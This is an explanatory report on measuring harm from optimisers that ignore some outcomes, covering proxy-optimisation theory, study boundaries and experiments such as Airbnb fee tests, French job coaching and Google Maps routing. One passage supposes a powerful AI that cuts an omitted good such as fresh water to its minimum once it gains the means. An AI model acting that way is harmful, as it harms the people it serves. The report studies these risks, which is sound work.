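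The first theorem leaves open whether people end up worse off, since an omitted attribute might not matter much. The second gives a condition under which the final value can be arbitrarily low, provided that the minimum for an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is that, for any level of value, the set of feasible states that reach it is *compact*. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads either to an infeasible state or to one worse than that level.

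In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that real minimums may not be that low. In his example, people value *x* + *y*, limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. An optimiser that maximises *x* alone ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0, so the total is about 4.25. That is a loss if the world began at (3, 3), where the total is 6, but a gain if it began at (2, 2), where the total is 4. Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, although optimisation can obviously do harm even when value has such a limit.

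Neth's replacement condition is more useful to an evaluator. Under this condition, optimisation eventually makes things worse than they are now if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and letting it fall to that minimum would be worse than today, whatever people gained in exchange. An evaluator can ask the people affected whether any gain would make up for that fall. If no saving in travel time would persuade residents to accept the heaviest possible traffic on their street, traffic on their street belongs on the list of outcomes.

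#### Where the assumptions hold

The model fits pricing best. A pricing agent's objective is usually profit, and each extra dollar a customer pays is a dollar the customer loses. But buyers don't lose everything, because they can refuse to buy. In the two-seller market described earlier, 73 of the 100 customers still bought at the monopoly price, so the product must have been worth at least that much to them.

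This fits routing less well. Cars and residents compete for the same streets, and the app's objective omits both the residents and the other drivers. But sending cars down a side street saves no time once it is as slow as the main road, so traffic there may stay well below the worst possible level.

Rebound fits the theorem worst, because the theorem assumes fixed resources and a more efficient machine gets more out of the same resources. A household can have more cooling and still use less electricity, as long as rebound is below 100%. The household also pays for its electricity, so its objective omits only the pollution.

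An optimiser may also start to sacrifice something its target omits only once it becomes more capable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a powerful AI system that values only one of two kinds of consumption and cuts the other, which might be fresh water, to its minimum. If the two are hard to separate, the AI makes this cut only after it discovers the technology to separate them. A harmless result today is therefore weaker evidence that a more capable version would be harmless.

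#### Why naming everything is not enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that an objective that includes every outcome can still fail if it trades them off at the wrong rates. In the paper's example, an AI agent runs a restaurant's kitchen, and its objective includes both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. The agent can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. Some objectives that always reward more of either outcome are still highest when the kitchen serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

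The proof shows that such objectives exist, but not that anyone is likely to write one. It does mean that a wrong weight is more dangerous in an optimiser's objective than in an evaluator's table. An evaluator who undervalues residents by half will misjudge one routing change, whereas an app with the same weight will keep searching for routes that score well because of the error.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting people revise the objective as conditions change. Their strongest guarantee requires people to know how much each attribute currently matters and the optimiser to leave everything outside the objective unchanged. Neth replies that people use simplified objectives because they can't measure all that. He prefers to stop optimising when things start getting worse overall, which requires knowing only whether they are getting better or worse. An evaluator can judge this by measuring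 the outcomes most likely to suffer, which are usually the ones the optimiser ignores.

### Where to stop

Every boundary leaves something out, even after it is widened. Tillman and colleagues compare milk cartons with returnable plastic bottles. The bottles are eventually made into electrical equipment, so a fair comparison has to include making similar equipment on the cartons' side. If the price or the chore of returning bottles changes how much milk people drink, the comparison should also include milk production.

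They recommend leaving out activities that have a negligible effect or are the same in both alternatives, which excludes a great deal. A larger system brings more uncertain data and assumptions. But they also report that processes outside a product's own supply chain often affect the result more than details within it, so an evaluator with limited time should usually examine more distant effects before measuring nearby ones more precisely.

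#### Follow the changes in behaviour

A workable rule is to include everyone whose behaviour the optimiser changes. This follows the principle in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Market information in life cycle assessment* that the data should reflect the processes a decision affects. For a routing app, this includes drivers who have never installed it and people who give up driving and take the train.

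The rule misses people who are harmed but don't change their own behaviour. A tenant whose rent rises may stay and pay, and a family on a newly busy street may have nowhere else to go. The rule should therefore also cover anyone affected by the changed behaviour. In a connected economy that could be almost everyone, so the evaluator still has to set a minimum size for the effects that count.

A stricter rule is to count only short, direct causal chains, as the GHG Management Institute's *A reporting statement for corporate mitigation intervention impacts* (2026) does for companies that want credit for reducing emissions. This is a sensible way to keep companies from taking credit for doubtful savings, but it works poorly for finding harm because it leaves out the indirect effects through which rebound and congestion spread.

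#### Wait until behaviour settles

Measurement should continue at least until people and competing programs have stopped adjusting to the optimiser. Commuters need time to try other routes, and pricing agents may take many rounds to reach stable prices. But behaviour may never settle if the developer updates the optimiser every month, and a longer study gives unrelated events more time to affect the results. It therefore helps to set a latest end date in advance.

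Some damage continues after behaviour has stopped changing. Tillman and colleagues note that pollutants often do harm for longer than anyone can survey the technology that released them. Traffic may settle in three months while its exhaust affects residents' health for years, so an evaluation has to cover a longer period for harm than for behaviour.

#### Try one wider boundary

After the main analysis, the evaluator can repeat it with one wider boundary and check whether the sign of the result changes. For digital products, the method in *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), provides a series of steps for widening the boundary. First-order effects come from the equipment itself, second-order effects from using it, and higher-order effects, including rebound, from changes in consumption and ways of life.

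If widening the boundary doesn't change the verdict, it is reasonable to stop there. The test can still mislead, because widening the boundary again might reverse the result, and an evaluator who wants a particular answer can choose a boundary that was never likely to matter. Estimates for wider boundaries also tend to be rougher. Ekvall (1999), in *System Expansion and Allocation in Life Cycle Assessment*, warns that models of indirect effects often rest on inaccurate assumptions. If the wider boundary does reverse the result, an honest evaluator reports that the result depends on the boundary and gives both figures.

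### Writing the outcomes down in advance

Even with only two defensible options for each of the five choices, there are 32 possible analyses of the same optimiser. Without inventing any numbers, a company could search them for one that favours its product, and a critic could search for one that condemns it. In the worked table, the company would report the hours saved by all drivers and the critic would report the traffic on the side streets.

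Chance can mislead even an evaluator with no preference. If an optimiser affects none of 20 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to worsen, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to worsen.

Haverkamp (2026) writes in *System boundary* that life cycle assessors must draw the boundary while defining a study's goal and scope, because the results depend so heavily on it. Similarly, before the study starts, an evaluator of an optimiser should write a dated record of each outcome and its unit, the people and area it covers, the length of the study, the baseline, and the smallest change that would matter. If the verdict will use a weighted sum, the record should also include the weights or a range for them. This stops anyone from changing the definition of success after seeing the results, though it can't settle whose values ought to define it.

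Evaluators should not ignore an unexpected outcome because it is missing from the fixed list. Nobody planning the water-cooler slots would have thought to measure conversation, and staff might mention it only months later. The evaluator should report such a discovery next to the planned results, label it as a later finding, and explain what prompted the search and how many other outcomes they examined. They should also keep the verdict based on the planned outcomes in the report, even if the discovery overturns it.

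A later finding deserves less confidence until it appears again in new data, such as data from another office or city. How long to wait depends on how serious the harm is. A city can wait for a second study before acting on a small rise in noise, but if ambulances are getting stuck on the new routes, it should change the routes first and confirm the cause afterwards.

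## Experiments that measure the effect on the whole system

After writing down the outcomes, an evaluator has to find out whether the optimiser changed them. Evaluators usually run a randomised experiment, in which a computer picks half the participants at random to use the optimiser and the evaluator compares the two halves. This works well for a headache pill, because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's headache. It can give badly misleading results when participants compete for the same thing.

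### Forty jobs for a hundred people

Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 40 vacancies, and an agency coaches 50 of the job seekers, chosen at random. The coached people fill 28 of the vacancies and the uncoached people fill the other 12. This means 56% of the coached group find work, compared with 24% of the uncoached group, a difference of 32 percentage points.

But employers would have filled all 40 posts anyway. Without the coaching, each half of the group would have got about 20 jobs, so the agency moved eight jobs from the uncoached half to the coached half. The 32-point gap combines a 16-point gain for the coached with a 16-point loss for the uncoached.

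*Interference* means that treating one participant changes another's results. Here, coaching one person lowers another's chance of a job. The *direct effect* is the difference between users and non-users within the same system, which is 32 points. The *total effect* is the difference in the system outcome between everyone using the optimiser and no one using it, which is zero because 40 people find work either way.

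The experiment could have given the same results in a town where coaching did a lot of good. Suppose that without coaching, 16 of the 40 posts would have stayed empty because too few applicants could get through an interview, and each half would have filled 12. Coaching then put 16 more people into work and took no jobs from the uncoached. The agency would see 28 jobs and 12 jobs in both towns, and a larger sample would only reduce the margin of error on the 32-point difference. To tell the towns apart, an evaluator has to know how uncoached people do in a place where nobody gets coaching.

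Interference can also hide an effect. Airbnb hosts sometimes copy their competitors' prices, so if a new tool leads some hosts to charge more, the hosts without it may follow, which would shrink the gap between the two groups. The German petrol stations described earlier are similar, because margins rose only when both stations in an area had the software.

### Randomising whole clusters

The simplest remedy is to randomise groups instead of individuals:

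1. Divide the participants into *clusters*, such as towns, so that people affect others in their own cluster but hardly anyone outside it.
2. Draw half of the clusters at random.
3. Give the optimiser to everyone in those clusters and to nobody in the rest.
4. Compare the average outcome in the two sets of clusters, counting everyone in them.

With 20 copies of the town above, the agency would coach all 100 job seekers in each of ten towns and none in the other ten. About 40 people would find work in each town, with or without coaching, so the 32-point gain would disappear.

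The design assumes that interference stops at the edge of the cluster. If coached people commute to the next town and take jobs there, the comparison towns look worse than they should and some of the bias comes back. Larger clusters leak less, but there are fewer of them, and the number of clusters matters much more than the number of people. If the members of a cluster tend to do well or badly together, a cluster of *m* people carries only as much information as

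*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people, where *ρ* is the correlation between two members' results. With 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 91.

#### Fees and price suggestions at Airbnb

Airbnb ran both kinds of experiment at once. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) describes a test on about 4.6 million listings over six days in March 2019. For listings that joined the site before a certain date, the treatment raised the guest fee and the control lowered it. Fees for newer listings did not change.

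The researchers built clusters from search records because Airbnb listings don't come in natural ones. Two listings that guests often look at in the same session probably compete. A program gave each listing 16 numbers, chosen so that listings from the same searches had similar numbers, and then repeatedly split the collection in two. For this test the researchers used clusters of at least 1,000 listings.

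The researchers then randomly assigned each cluster to one of two methods of setting fees. In a quarter of the clusters, a coin toss decided each listing's fee. In the other three quarters, every listing in a cluster got the same fee. To keep the groups comparable, they first sorted the clusters into sets of eight with similar past bookings and made the random draws within each set.

The listing-by-listing method gave an estimated loss of 0.207 bookings per listing from the higher fees, and the cluster method gave 0.142. Airbnb multiplied both figures by an undisclosed constant, so only their ratio is meaningful. The estimates probably differ because some guests who saw a higher fee on one flat booked a similar flat with a lower fee. The listing-by-listing comparison counts each of those bookings twice, as a loss for one listing and a gain for the other, although Airbnb lost no booking. When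 fees rise on all the similar flats, guests have fewer places to switch to.

Holtz and colleagues analysed both parts together and attributed 32.6% of the listing-by-listing estimate to interference, give or take about 13 points. They regard this as a lower bound, because some guests switch between clusters too. A forecast of the effect of a general fee change based on the simple experiment would have predicted 46% more lost bookings than the cluster experiment implies. Both methods showed an effect in the same direction, whereas in the town with 40 vacancies the simple comparison shows a large effect where there is none.

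Their other experiment tested an actual optimiser, the algorithm that suggests prices to hosts, which is designed to serve each host's goals rather than those of the market as a whole. A new version generally suggested higher prices, about 4% higher on nights when hosts let the software set the price freely. The estimated loss was 0.106 bookings per listing when the test compared individual listings, but it was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the test compared whole clusters. Interference accounted for an estimated 54% of the first figure, but the joint analysis could not rule out that the two methods agreed.

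The sample was again more than 4.5 million listings, this time in smaller clusters and over about a month. It still wasn't enough, because many hosts ignore the suggestions, and a treatment that changes few people's behaviour has a small average effect. Anyone evaluating an advisory tool should expect this problem, and a null result from a cluster experiment may only mean that hardly anyone took the advice.

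### Varying the share of users between clusters

A cluster experiment compares everyone with no one. Many optimisers will never reach everyone, and the harm may depend on how many people use them, as it did with the routing apps. *Randomised saturation* measures this by adding a second random draw:

1. Sort the clusters into sets that resemble one another.
2. Within each set, randomly give each cluster a share, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.
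3. In each cluster, randomly pick that share of people to receive the optimiser.
4. Compare users with non-users in the same cluster, and compare those non-users with people in the clusters at 0%.

The last comparison is new because it measures harm to people who never used the optimiser. The table applies the design to copies of the imaginary town, each with 40 vacancies, assuming that a coached person is 28/12 times as likely to get a post as an uncoached one in every copy.

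| Share coached | Coached people with jobs | Uncoached people with jobs | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40% | 40% |
| 25% | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| 50% | 56% | 24% | 40% |
| 75% | 47% | 20% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | – | 40% |

The direct effect of coaching falls from 40 points to 27 as it spreads from a quarter of people to three quarters. A small pilot would therefore make the programme look better than a large one, although neither creates any jobs. Cornacchia and colleagues varied adoption similarly for Florence, Milan and Rome, but they used a simulation, so they had to assume how drivers react.

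Like the cluster design, randomised saturation fails if effects leak between clusters. It also needs more clusters, because it splits them among several treatment shares. Those shares have to differ in practice as well. If few people accept the optimiser, a cluster where 75% are offered it may hardly differ from one where 25% are.

#### Job coaching in France

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used this design to study real job coaching in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012). The French government paid private agencies to help find work for people under 30 who had at least a two-year degree and had been out of steady work for six months or more. An agency earned up to €2,100 per person, with one part paid for enrolling them, another for finding them a job of at least six months, and the rest if they were still employed six months later.

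The researchers took 235 areas, each served by one public employment office, and sorted them into 47 sets of five. Each area in a set got a different one of the five shares. From late 2007, the researchers drew people from the monthly lists of eligible job seekers and passed their names to the agencies. People who were not drawn kept the ordinary public service.

Eight months later, among people who had been out of work at the start, those offered coaching were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who were not offered it. But the people in those areas who were not offered coaching were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no coaching. Compared with living in an area without the programme, being offered coaching therefore raised the chance of having a stable job by about 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from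 zero. After a year, the gap between the two groups in the same areas had also disappeared.

The offer did so little partly because only 43% of the unemployed people who received it enrolled. The others faced the extra competition without getting the help. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 people who enrolled, 36 found stable work because of the programme. They also estimate that 48 of the roughly 2,300 eligible people in the same areas who did not take part lost out on a job. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the net loss of 12, because zero is well within the margin of error. A study that left out the areas without the programme would have reported a gain of 57 jobs per 1,000 and no losses.

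The evidence of displacement is weaker than those round numbers make it seem. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and it comes mainly from men, which nobody expected and the researchers could not fully explain. But the loss was largest where jobs were scarce, as their theory predicted. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials of social policy, puts it at 7.7 points in the most competitive markets. The version published in 2013 also concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. That seems a fair reading, but it would not be fair to conclude that coaching destroys jobs.

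Using five different shares turned out to matter less than including areas with no coaching. Eligible people made up only about 19% of young job seekers, so moving from a 25% area to a 75% area changed the share of young job seekers offered coaching by less than ten points. The researchers could not detect any difference between the shares and had to pool them. They also had no data on job seekers outside the programme's target group, such as people without degrees, who may also have lost jobs to those coached, in which case the true displacement was larger.

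The experiment also had problems that no statistical design could have prevented. The official lists were out of date, so nearly half of the people surveyed said they already had a job when the researchers drew their names. In July 2008 the ministry offered the agencies a separate, better-paid contract. The agencies nearly stopped running the experimental programme and began enrolling people from the comparison group in the new one, so the researchers left the last three monthly groups out of the analysis.

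Leakage between areas seems to have been a smaller problem. Only 17% of eligible people who found work had to move for it, and the results held up without the region around Lille, where treated and untreated areas border each other. Any leakage would have made the displacement look smaller than it was.

### Switching the whole system on and off

Some systems cannot be split into clusters. A city's traffic is one network, and a driver from any part of it can delay a driver from any other. A *switchback* experiment compares the system with itself at different times:

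1. Divide the calendar into periods, such as days.
2. Choose which periods will have the optimiser on, either at random or by alternating.
3. Switch it on or off for the whole system at the start of each period.
4. Compare the outcome in the two kinds of period, allowing for the weather, the day of the week and anything else that differs between them.

The important assumption is that the effects of one period don't last into the next. If they do, there is *carry-over*, which is interference between days instead of between people. It can bias the result in either direction.

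Suppose a shop sells 100 umbrellas a day and a pricing program cuts the price every other day. Each time, ten customers who would have bought the next day buy early. Sales are then 110 on the days with the program and 90 on the others. The comparison shows a gain of 20 a day, although the shop sells no more umbrellas overall. Now suppose a traffic program, also run every other day, cuts the average trip from 30 minutes to 28, but half the improvement lasts into the next day because some drivers remember the better route. The off days average 29 minutes, so the measured saving is one minute instead of two.

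Evaluators can reduce carry-over by making the periods longer and discarding the first part of each. This leaves them with less data, since a year has 365 daily periods but only 52 weekly ones. It also doesn't remove carry-over from responses that take months. Evaluators could never use a switchback to test job coaching, because the effect of coaching someone in March lasts into April, and a job filled in March is no longer vacant.

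### Google's experiment in ten cities

The largest experiment on routing so far is a switchback that Google ran on Google Maps in ten American cities, including Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta and Seattle. The results appeared in *Nature Cities* in June 2026 as *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) summarise them on the company's research site in *The power of collaboration*.

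In each city the team picked roughly 100 stretches of road with regular jams. On treatment days, Google Maps added a penalty to those stretches when it compared routes, so it recommended another route if one took about as long and used similar kinds of road. The penalty was too small to change the directions if the alternative was much slower. On control days, Google Maps worked as normal.

The two versions alternated daily for six months, and the change applied to the whole city at once. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict alternation gives each city a Monday with the change and then a Monday without it, so both versions get a similar share of busy weekdays. The change altered the recommendation for under 2% of the trips Google observed.

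Speeds on the targeted stretches rose by about 2%, and fuel use per unit of distance there fell by between 0.5 and 1%. Across all the affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. These figures are median estimates averaged over the cities. SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), reported that targeting highways worked best, with gains of about 4.6% in places such as Los Angeles.

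The 0.35% matters more than the 2%, because moving cars off a crowded road will nearly always speed up that road but may slow the others by more. That did not happen here. The gain is tiny for any one person, about six seconds on half an hour of driving on the affected roads, but for 100,000 such drivers it adds up to about 175 hours a day.

The environmental gain is less certain, but even the larger of two estimates is small for a big city. Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per city per year, while SFGate gives about 1,000 tons a year, equal to the emissions of about 200 vehicles.

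#### What the result means for routing apps

The experiment found that traffic moved faster overall when Google Maps routed a small minority of drivers by a slightly different rule, even though it was already giving drivers good individual routes. The theory of selfish routing predicts this, and there is now evidence for it from real roads. Michael Manville, an urban planning professor at UCLA who had no part in the study, told SFGate it was "a pretty nice empirical illustration of a longstanding idea."

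The experiment doesn't show that routing apps make traffic worse than it would be without them. Google Maps ran as usual on the control days, so the experiment compared two versions of an app. The change could save another six seconds in a city where apps had already cut every trip by ten minutes, or in a city where apps had made every trip slower. Measuring the effect of the apps themselves would require switching them all off for whole days, including those made by Google's competitors.

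An ordinary randomised comparison would have been useless here, for the opposite reason from the job-coaching example. The diverted drivers' new routes were about as fast as their old ones, or perhaps a little slower, while much of the benefit went to people who stayed on the main road, whether or not they used the app. Comparing diverted drivers with the rest could therefore have shown no direct effect, or a negative one, even though the total effect was positive.

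Average speeds also do not show how the diverted drivers fared, because a driver can travel faster on a longer road and still arrive later. SFGate reports that travel times fell by 0.7%, which suggests that any losses were small, but an average can fall even when some trips take longer. An evaluator who cared about fairness would want a separate figure for the diverted drivers.

Carry-over from one day to the next was probably modest, since most jams clear overnight. Some drivers may have learned a new route on a treatment day and used it again on a control day, which would make the measured gain too small. Over the long run, the measured gain is more likely to be too large. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author at the University of California, Berkeley, told SFGate that if such a scheme worked too well, more people would start driving and cancel the benefit. An experiment that alternates daily can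 hardly detect this rebound, because people don't buy cars in response to changes that last only a day.

Google designed the intervention, ran it and supplied the software whose performance was at stake. Academics took part, including Bayen and Cabannes, whose work on Los Angeles appeared earlier, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment without the company's help. This doesn't justify dismissing the result, since the effects are small and fit the theory, and the study includes the caveat that Google's normal product could have been doing better. But the company chose the question, and a test against no app at all would have been much riskier for it. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the cities or the drivers.

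### Choosing a design

An evaluator should first estimate how long the system takes to react when the optimiser starts and to revert when it stops, because a slow response can rule out a switchback. Traffic makes most of the change in either direction within a day, but rents take longer because many tenants sign year-long leases.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how many clusters are truly separate. With six towns, three treated, there are only 20 ways to choose the treated towns. Even if every treated town did worse than every untreated one, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. With ten treated and ten untreated towns, there are 184,756 ways to choose, so chance is a much less plausible explanation for a clear pattern.

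The size of the effect determines how many clusters are enough. For a reasonable chance (80%) of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, each side of the comparison needs roughly

16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

clusters, where *s* is the standard deviation of the outcome between clusters and *d* is the smallest effect worth finding. If employment rates typically differ by 5 points between towns, finding a 5-point effect takes 16 towns on each side. A 2-point effect takes 100, and a 1-point effect takes 400. Halving the effect always quadruples the number. Data from before the experiment can reduce *s*, which is why both the Airbnb and the French researchers matched similar clusters first.

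The same rule works roughly for a switchback, with days in place of towns. Google could detect a change of a fraction of one per cent with only ten cities because six months gave well over a thousand city-days. City-days are not fully independent, because a storm or a holiday can affect several days or cities together, so the number needed is somewhat higher than the rule gives.

| Separate clusters | Response | Design to try first | Effect it can detect |
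|---|---|---|---|
| Dozens | Slow or fast | Whole clusters | Large |
| Hundreds | Slow or fast | Whole clusters, or varied shares if harm depends on adoption | Moderate |
| One or a few | Fast, and quick to reset | Switchback | Small, with enough periods |
| One or a few | Slow | None of the three | – |

An evaluator can adapt and combine these designs. With ten cities, it is better to switch five on while the other five are off, so that a national holiday or a jump in the petrol price affects both groups equally. With only 60 clusters, testing three shares, such as 0, 50 and 100%, will usually be more informative than testing five, because each share then has 20 clusters instead of 12. A developer who tests AI agents in a simulated market can restart it from the same point each time, which removes carry-over.

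The situation in the last row of the table is common, since companies often release an optimiser to everyone on the same day and its effects on prices or habits take a year to appear. A company can avoid this by releasing the optimiser in some randomly chosen cities first and the others later. This adds little work if the release was going to be gradual anyway, but the company has to do it from the start, because once everyone has the optimiser, there is no city without it left for comparison.

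## Detecting the divergence without an experiment

Once everyone has an optimiser, an evaluator has to work from existing records. Sometimes these include a period without the optimiser to compare against, such as an hour when a server failure took it offline. Even without such a period, the evaluator can calculate how far the system is from its best possible state, or look for signs of harm in the optimiser's decisions.

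### Outages and staggered adoption

A *natural experiment* is an event that changes who has the optimiser for reasons unrelated to the outcome. An unexpected outage works like a switchback that nobody planned:

1. List the full outages in the provider's incident log.
2. Measure the system outcome while the service is down.
3. Measure it at the same time of day on several earlier days, and compare.
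4. Repeat the comparison with invented outage dates, which should show no effect.

Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) applied this method to the stock market, using 21 ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compared each five-minute interval with the same interval on the previous five trading days. Small investors traded 5.6% less during outages, so some were evidently using ChatGPT to trade. Shares also moved together less. A single common factor explained 11% of the variation in returns, compared with 17% on the earlier days, and the market-wide part of volatility fell by 27.5%.

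ChatGPT therefore seems to lead small investors to trade on similar ideas, which makes the whole market less stable. But the study's 1.56 million observations come from only 21 outages, and the 27.5% fall is surprisingly large given that small investors' trading fell by only about 6%. A few outages in quiet hours could explain part of the fall. The data also don't cover individual accounts, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT's users made better trades. The study is therefore evidence of a worse outcome for the system, but not yet of a divergence.

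The effect also depends on who loses access. *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (2022) examines outages at stockbrokers. During outages at Robinhood, which caters to inexperienced investors, the shares most popular with small investors became easier to trade and less volatile. Outages at traditional brokers had the opposite effect.

Outages are too short to reveal slow responses such as rebound, but a legal ban can last longer. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT and found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than those in less exposed firms. This is a direct effect. The loss to Italian firms as a whole was smaller if some of the less exposed firms gained customers from the more exposed ones.

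#### When adoption spreads gradually

When an optimiser is adopted gradually, an evaluator can also compare places that have started using it with places that haven't. Suppose the average rent rises from $1,000 to $1,060 in a city where landlords start using pricing software. In a similar city where they don't use it yet, it rises from $1,000 to $1,040. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or $20. This assumes that rents would have risen by the same amount in both cities without the software, which the evaluator can partly check by comparing the cities in earlier years.

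A city that adopted the software earlier makes a poor comparison, because its rents may still be rising as a result. If they rose by $60 too, the estimated effect would be zero. This is a danger with pricing algorithms because their effects can be delayed. In the German petrol study, Assad and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in an area had adopted the software, so an evaluator who stopped after six months would have missed the increase.

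#### When nobody knows the adoption dates

In the petrol study, the researchers inferred the dates from a 2016 to 2018 record of prices:

1. For each station, calculate three weekly measures: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival.
2. For each measure, test every week as a possible break, and pick the one where behaviour before and after differs most.
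3. Count the station as an adopter if at least two of its three breaks fall within four weeks of each other.

About 30% of stations qualified. Competition Policy International reports that a later version of the study used four measures and found about 20%.

Every station has a week where the difference is largest, even if nothing important happened. If the three weeks fell at random over three years, about 13% of stations would have two of them within a four-week window by chance. Ignoring small breaks would lower that share. Chance dates would also be spread evenly over the period, but most of the dates fell around the software's release in mid-2017. A harder problem is that a station may start changing its prices more often because its rival has adopted the software, and the method could then count both as adopters.

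### Measuring the distance from the best traffic pattern

An evaluator with no comparison can still ask how much better the system could be. For roads, this means estimating the price of anarchy from recorded traffic. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2018) does this for eastern Massachusetts, using average speeds for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 stretches of road and the number of cars each road could carry.

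They assumed that the travel time on a road is

*t*₀ · *f*(*x* ÷ *m*)

where *t*₀ is the time when the road is empty, *x* is the number of cars per hour, *m* is the road's capacity, and *f* is a curve that all the roads share. The calculation then has six steps:

1. Convert the recorded speeds into numbers of cars, using a standard model of traffic flow.
2. Estimate how many people drive between each pair of places.
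3. Find the curve *f* that brings the recorded traffic as close as possible to the Wardrop equilibrium described earlier.
4. Adjust the estimated trips until the model's equilibrium matches the recorded traffic.
5. Keep the trips and the curve, and calculate the routes that give the lowest total travel time.
6. Divide the total time for the recorded traffic by the total from step 5.

Step 5 needs no new software. If the toll term from Pigou's example, *x* · *t*′(*x*), is added to the time on each road, a program that finds the equilibrium will find the optimum instead.

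Zhang and colleagues estimated the ratio for evening traffic in April 2012 on three highway networks of different sizes. The average was about 1.5 on all three, so the best routes would have cut total travel time by a third. On the medium-sized network, the ratio was close to 1 on some days and above 2.2 on others. These daily ratios did not obviously correlate with those for the larger network, which contains the medium-sized one. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding roads changes which routes are possible, but measurement error would explain the mismatch just as well, so the averages are more believable than the ratio for any one day.

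The method can't test its main assumption, that drivers are close to equilibrium. If they were not, step 3 would still produce a curve, but it would be wrong. The networks also left out local streets, where much of the harm from routing apps occurs.

#### Bounds from students' journeys

In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) used data from thousands of students in Singapore who wore sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds, rather than modelling delays. For each morning trip to school, the researchers also looked up how long Google's directions service said the best route would take in light and heavy traffic.

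Dividing the total recorded time by the light-traffic total gives an upper bound, because no plan could get everyone to school faster than nearly empty roads would. Dividing it by the heavy-traffic total gives a lower bound, assuming a coordinated plan would do at least as well as the best routes in heavy traffic. The ratio was between 1.11 and 1.22 for all students, about 1 for those who took public transport, and between 1.40 and 1.94 for those who travelled by car.

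The lower bound for cars probably doesn't measure selfish routing. If every driver took the fastest route, the recorded time would equal Google's heavy-traffic time and the lower bound would be 1, however much the drivers delayed one another. The extra 40% must come from something else, such as slower routes, stops on the way or errors in the data.

The students' data partly support the equilibrium assumption. Monnot and colleagues compared each student with the fastest one who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time, using the same means of transport. The median gap was 4 minutes 40 seconds, leaving out the fastest students and the slowest 5%. Among students who always used the same means of transport, about 94% also took the same route every day.

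A follow-up paper, *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (Benita, Bilò and colleagues, 2020), explains why real ratios should be lower than the theoretical worst cases. Few real drivers choose between routes as unequal as Pigou's two roads, one of which takes no time when empty. Nearly 80% of the commuters considered only routes that, on empty roads, would take at most twice as long as the fastest one. With that restriction, the worst possible ratio for delays that grow with the fourth power of traffic falls from 2.15 to 1.70. The highest daily figures from Massachusetts are above both limits, which suggests either error or very steep delay curves.

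None of these ratios measures the effect of an app. An evaluator would need one estimate from before the app spread and another from afterwards, and even then the ratio could fall because traffic got worse. Benita and colleagues cite proofs that, for many realistic delay curves, the ratio approaches 1 when traffic is extremely heavy. Better routes hardly help if every road is jammed. The evaluator should therefore report total travel time along with the ratio.

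### Splitting a change into scale, mix and efficiency

Decomposition needs even less data. It splits a change in total use into *scale* (how much people do), *mix* (which kinds of thing they do) and *efficiency* (how much each kind uses).

Suppose an AI service handles 100 million requests a month at 1 watt-hour each, for a total of 100 megawatt-hours. A year later it handles 180 million at 0.6 watt-hours each, and the total is 108. With only two factors, the calculation is:

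- **Scale:** the change in requests multiplied by the average energy per request over the two dates, 80 million × 0.8 = +64 megawatt-hours.
- **Efficiency:** the change in energy per request multiplied by the average number of requests, −0.4 × 140 million = −56 megawatt-hours.

The two parts add up to the actual increase of 8. The calculation doesn't show what would have happened without the improvement, so we can't conclude from it that efficiency saved 56 megawatt-hours.

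If the service would have grown to 180 million requests without the improvement, it would have used 180 megawatt-hours, so the improvement saved 72. If it would have stayed at 100 million requests, it would have used 100 megawatt-hours, so the improvement added 8, which is a case of backfire. The decomposition is the same in both cases. The improvement breaks even if the service would otherwise have had 108 million requests, because at the old 1 watt-hour each, those would also have used 108 megawatt-hours. An evaluator who can't estimate the counterfactual exactly may still be able to judge whether it was above or below 108 million.

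When the service does several kinds of work, the mix affects its average energy use. Suppose a short answer takes 1 unit of energy and a long one takes 10, and a tenth of the answers are long. The average is 1.9 units. A new model halves the energy for both kinds, but half its answers are long, so the average rises to 2.75. By the same averaging method, the change in mix added 2.7 units and the efficiency gain removed 1.85. Someone who saw only the overall averages would wrongly conclude that the model had become less efficient.

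### Auditing pricing algorithms

#### Regret tests

A seller's *regret* is the extra profit it could have made by choosing different prices if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. In the two-seller market described earlier, a seller that keeps charging the monopoly price of 1.92 has a regret of about 7 per round, because it could have earned that much more by undercutting its rival. A seller has no regret at the competitive price.

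By design, the test ignores the price war that might follow a price cut. A seller that keeps its price high to avoid retaliation will therefore show regret, even if its decision was sensible in the long run.

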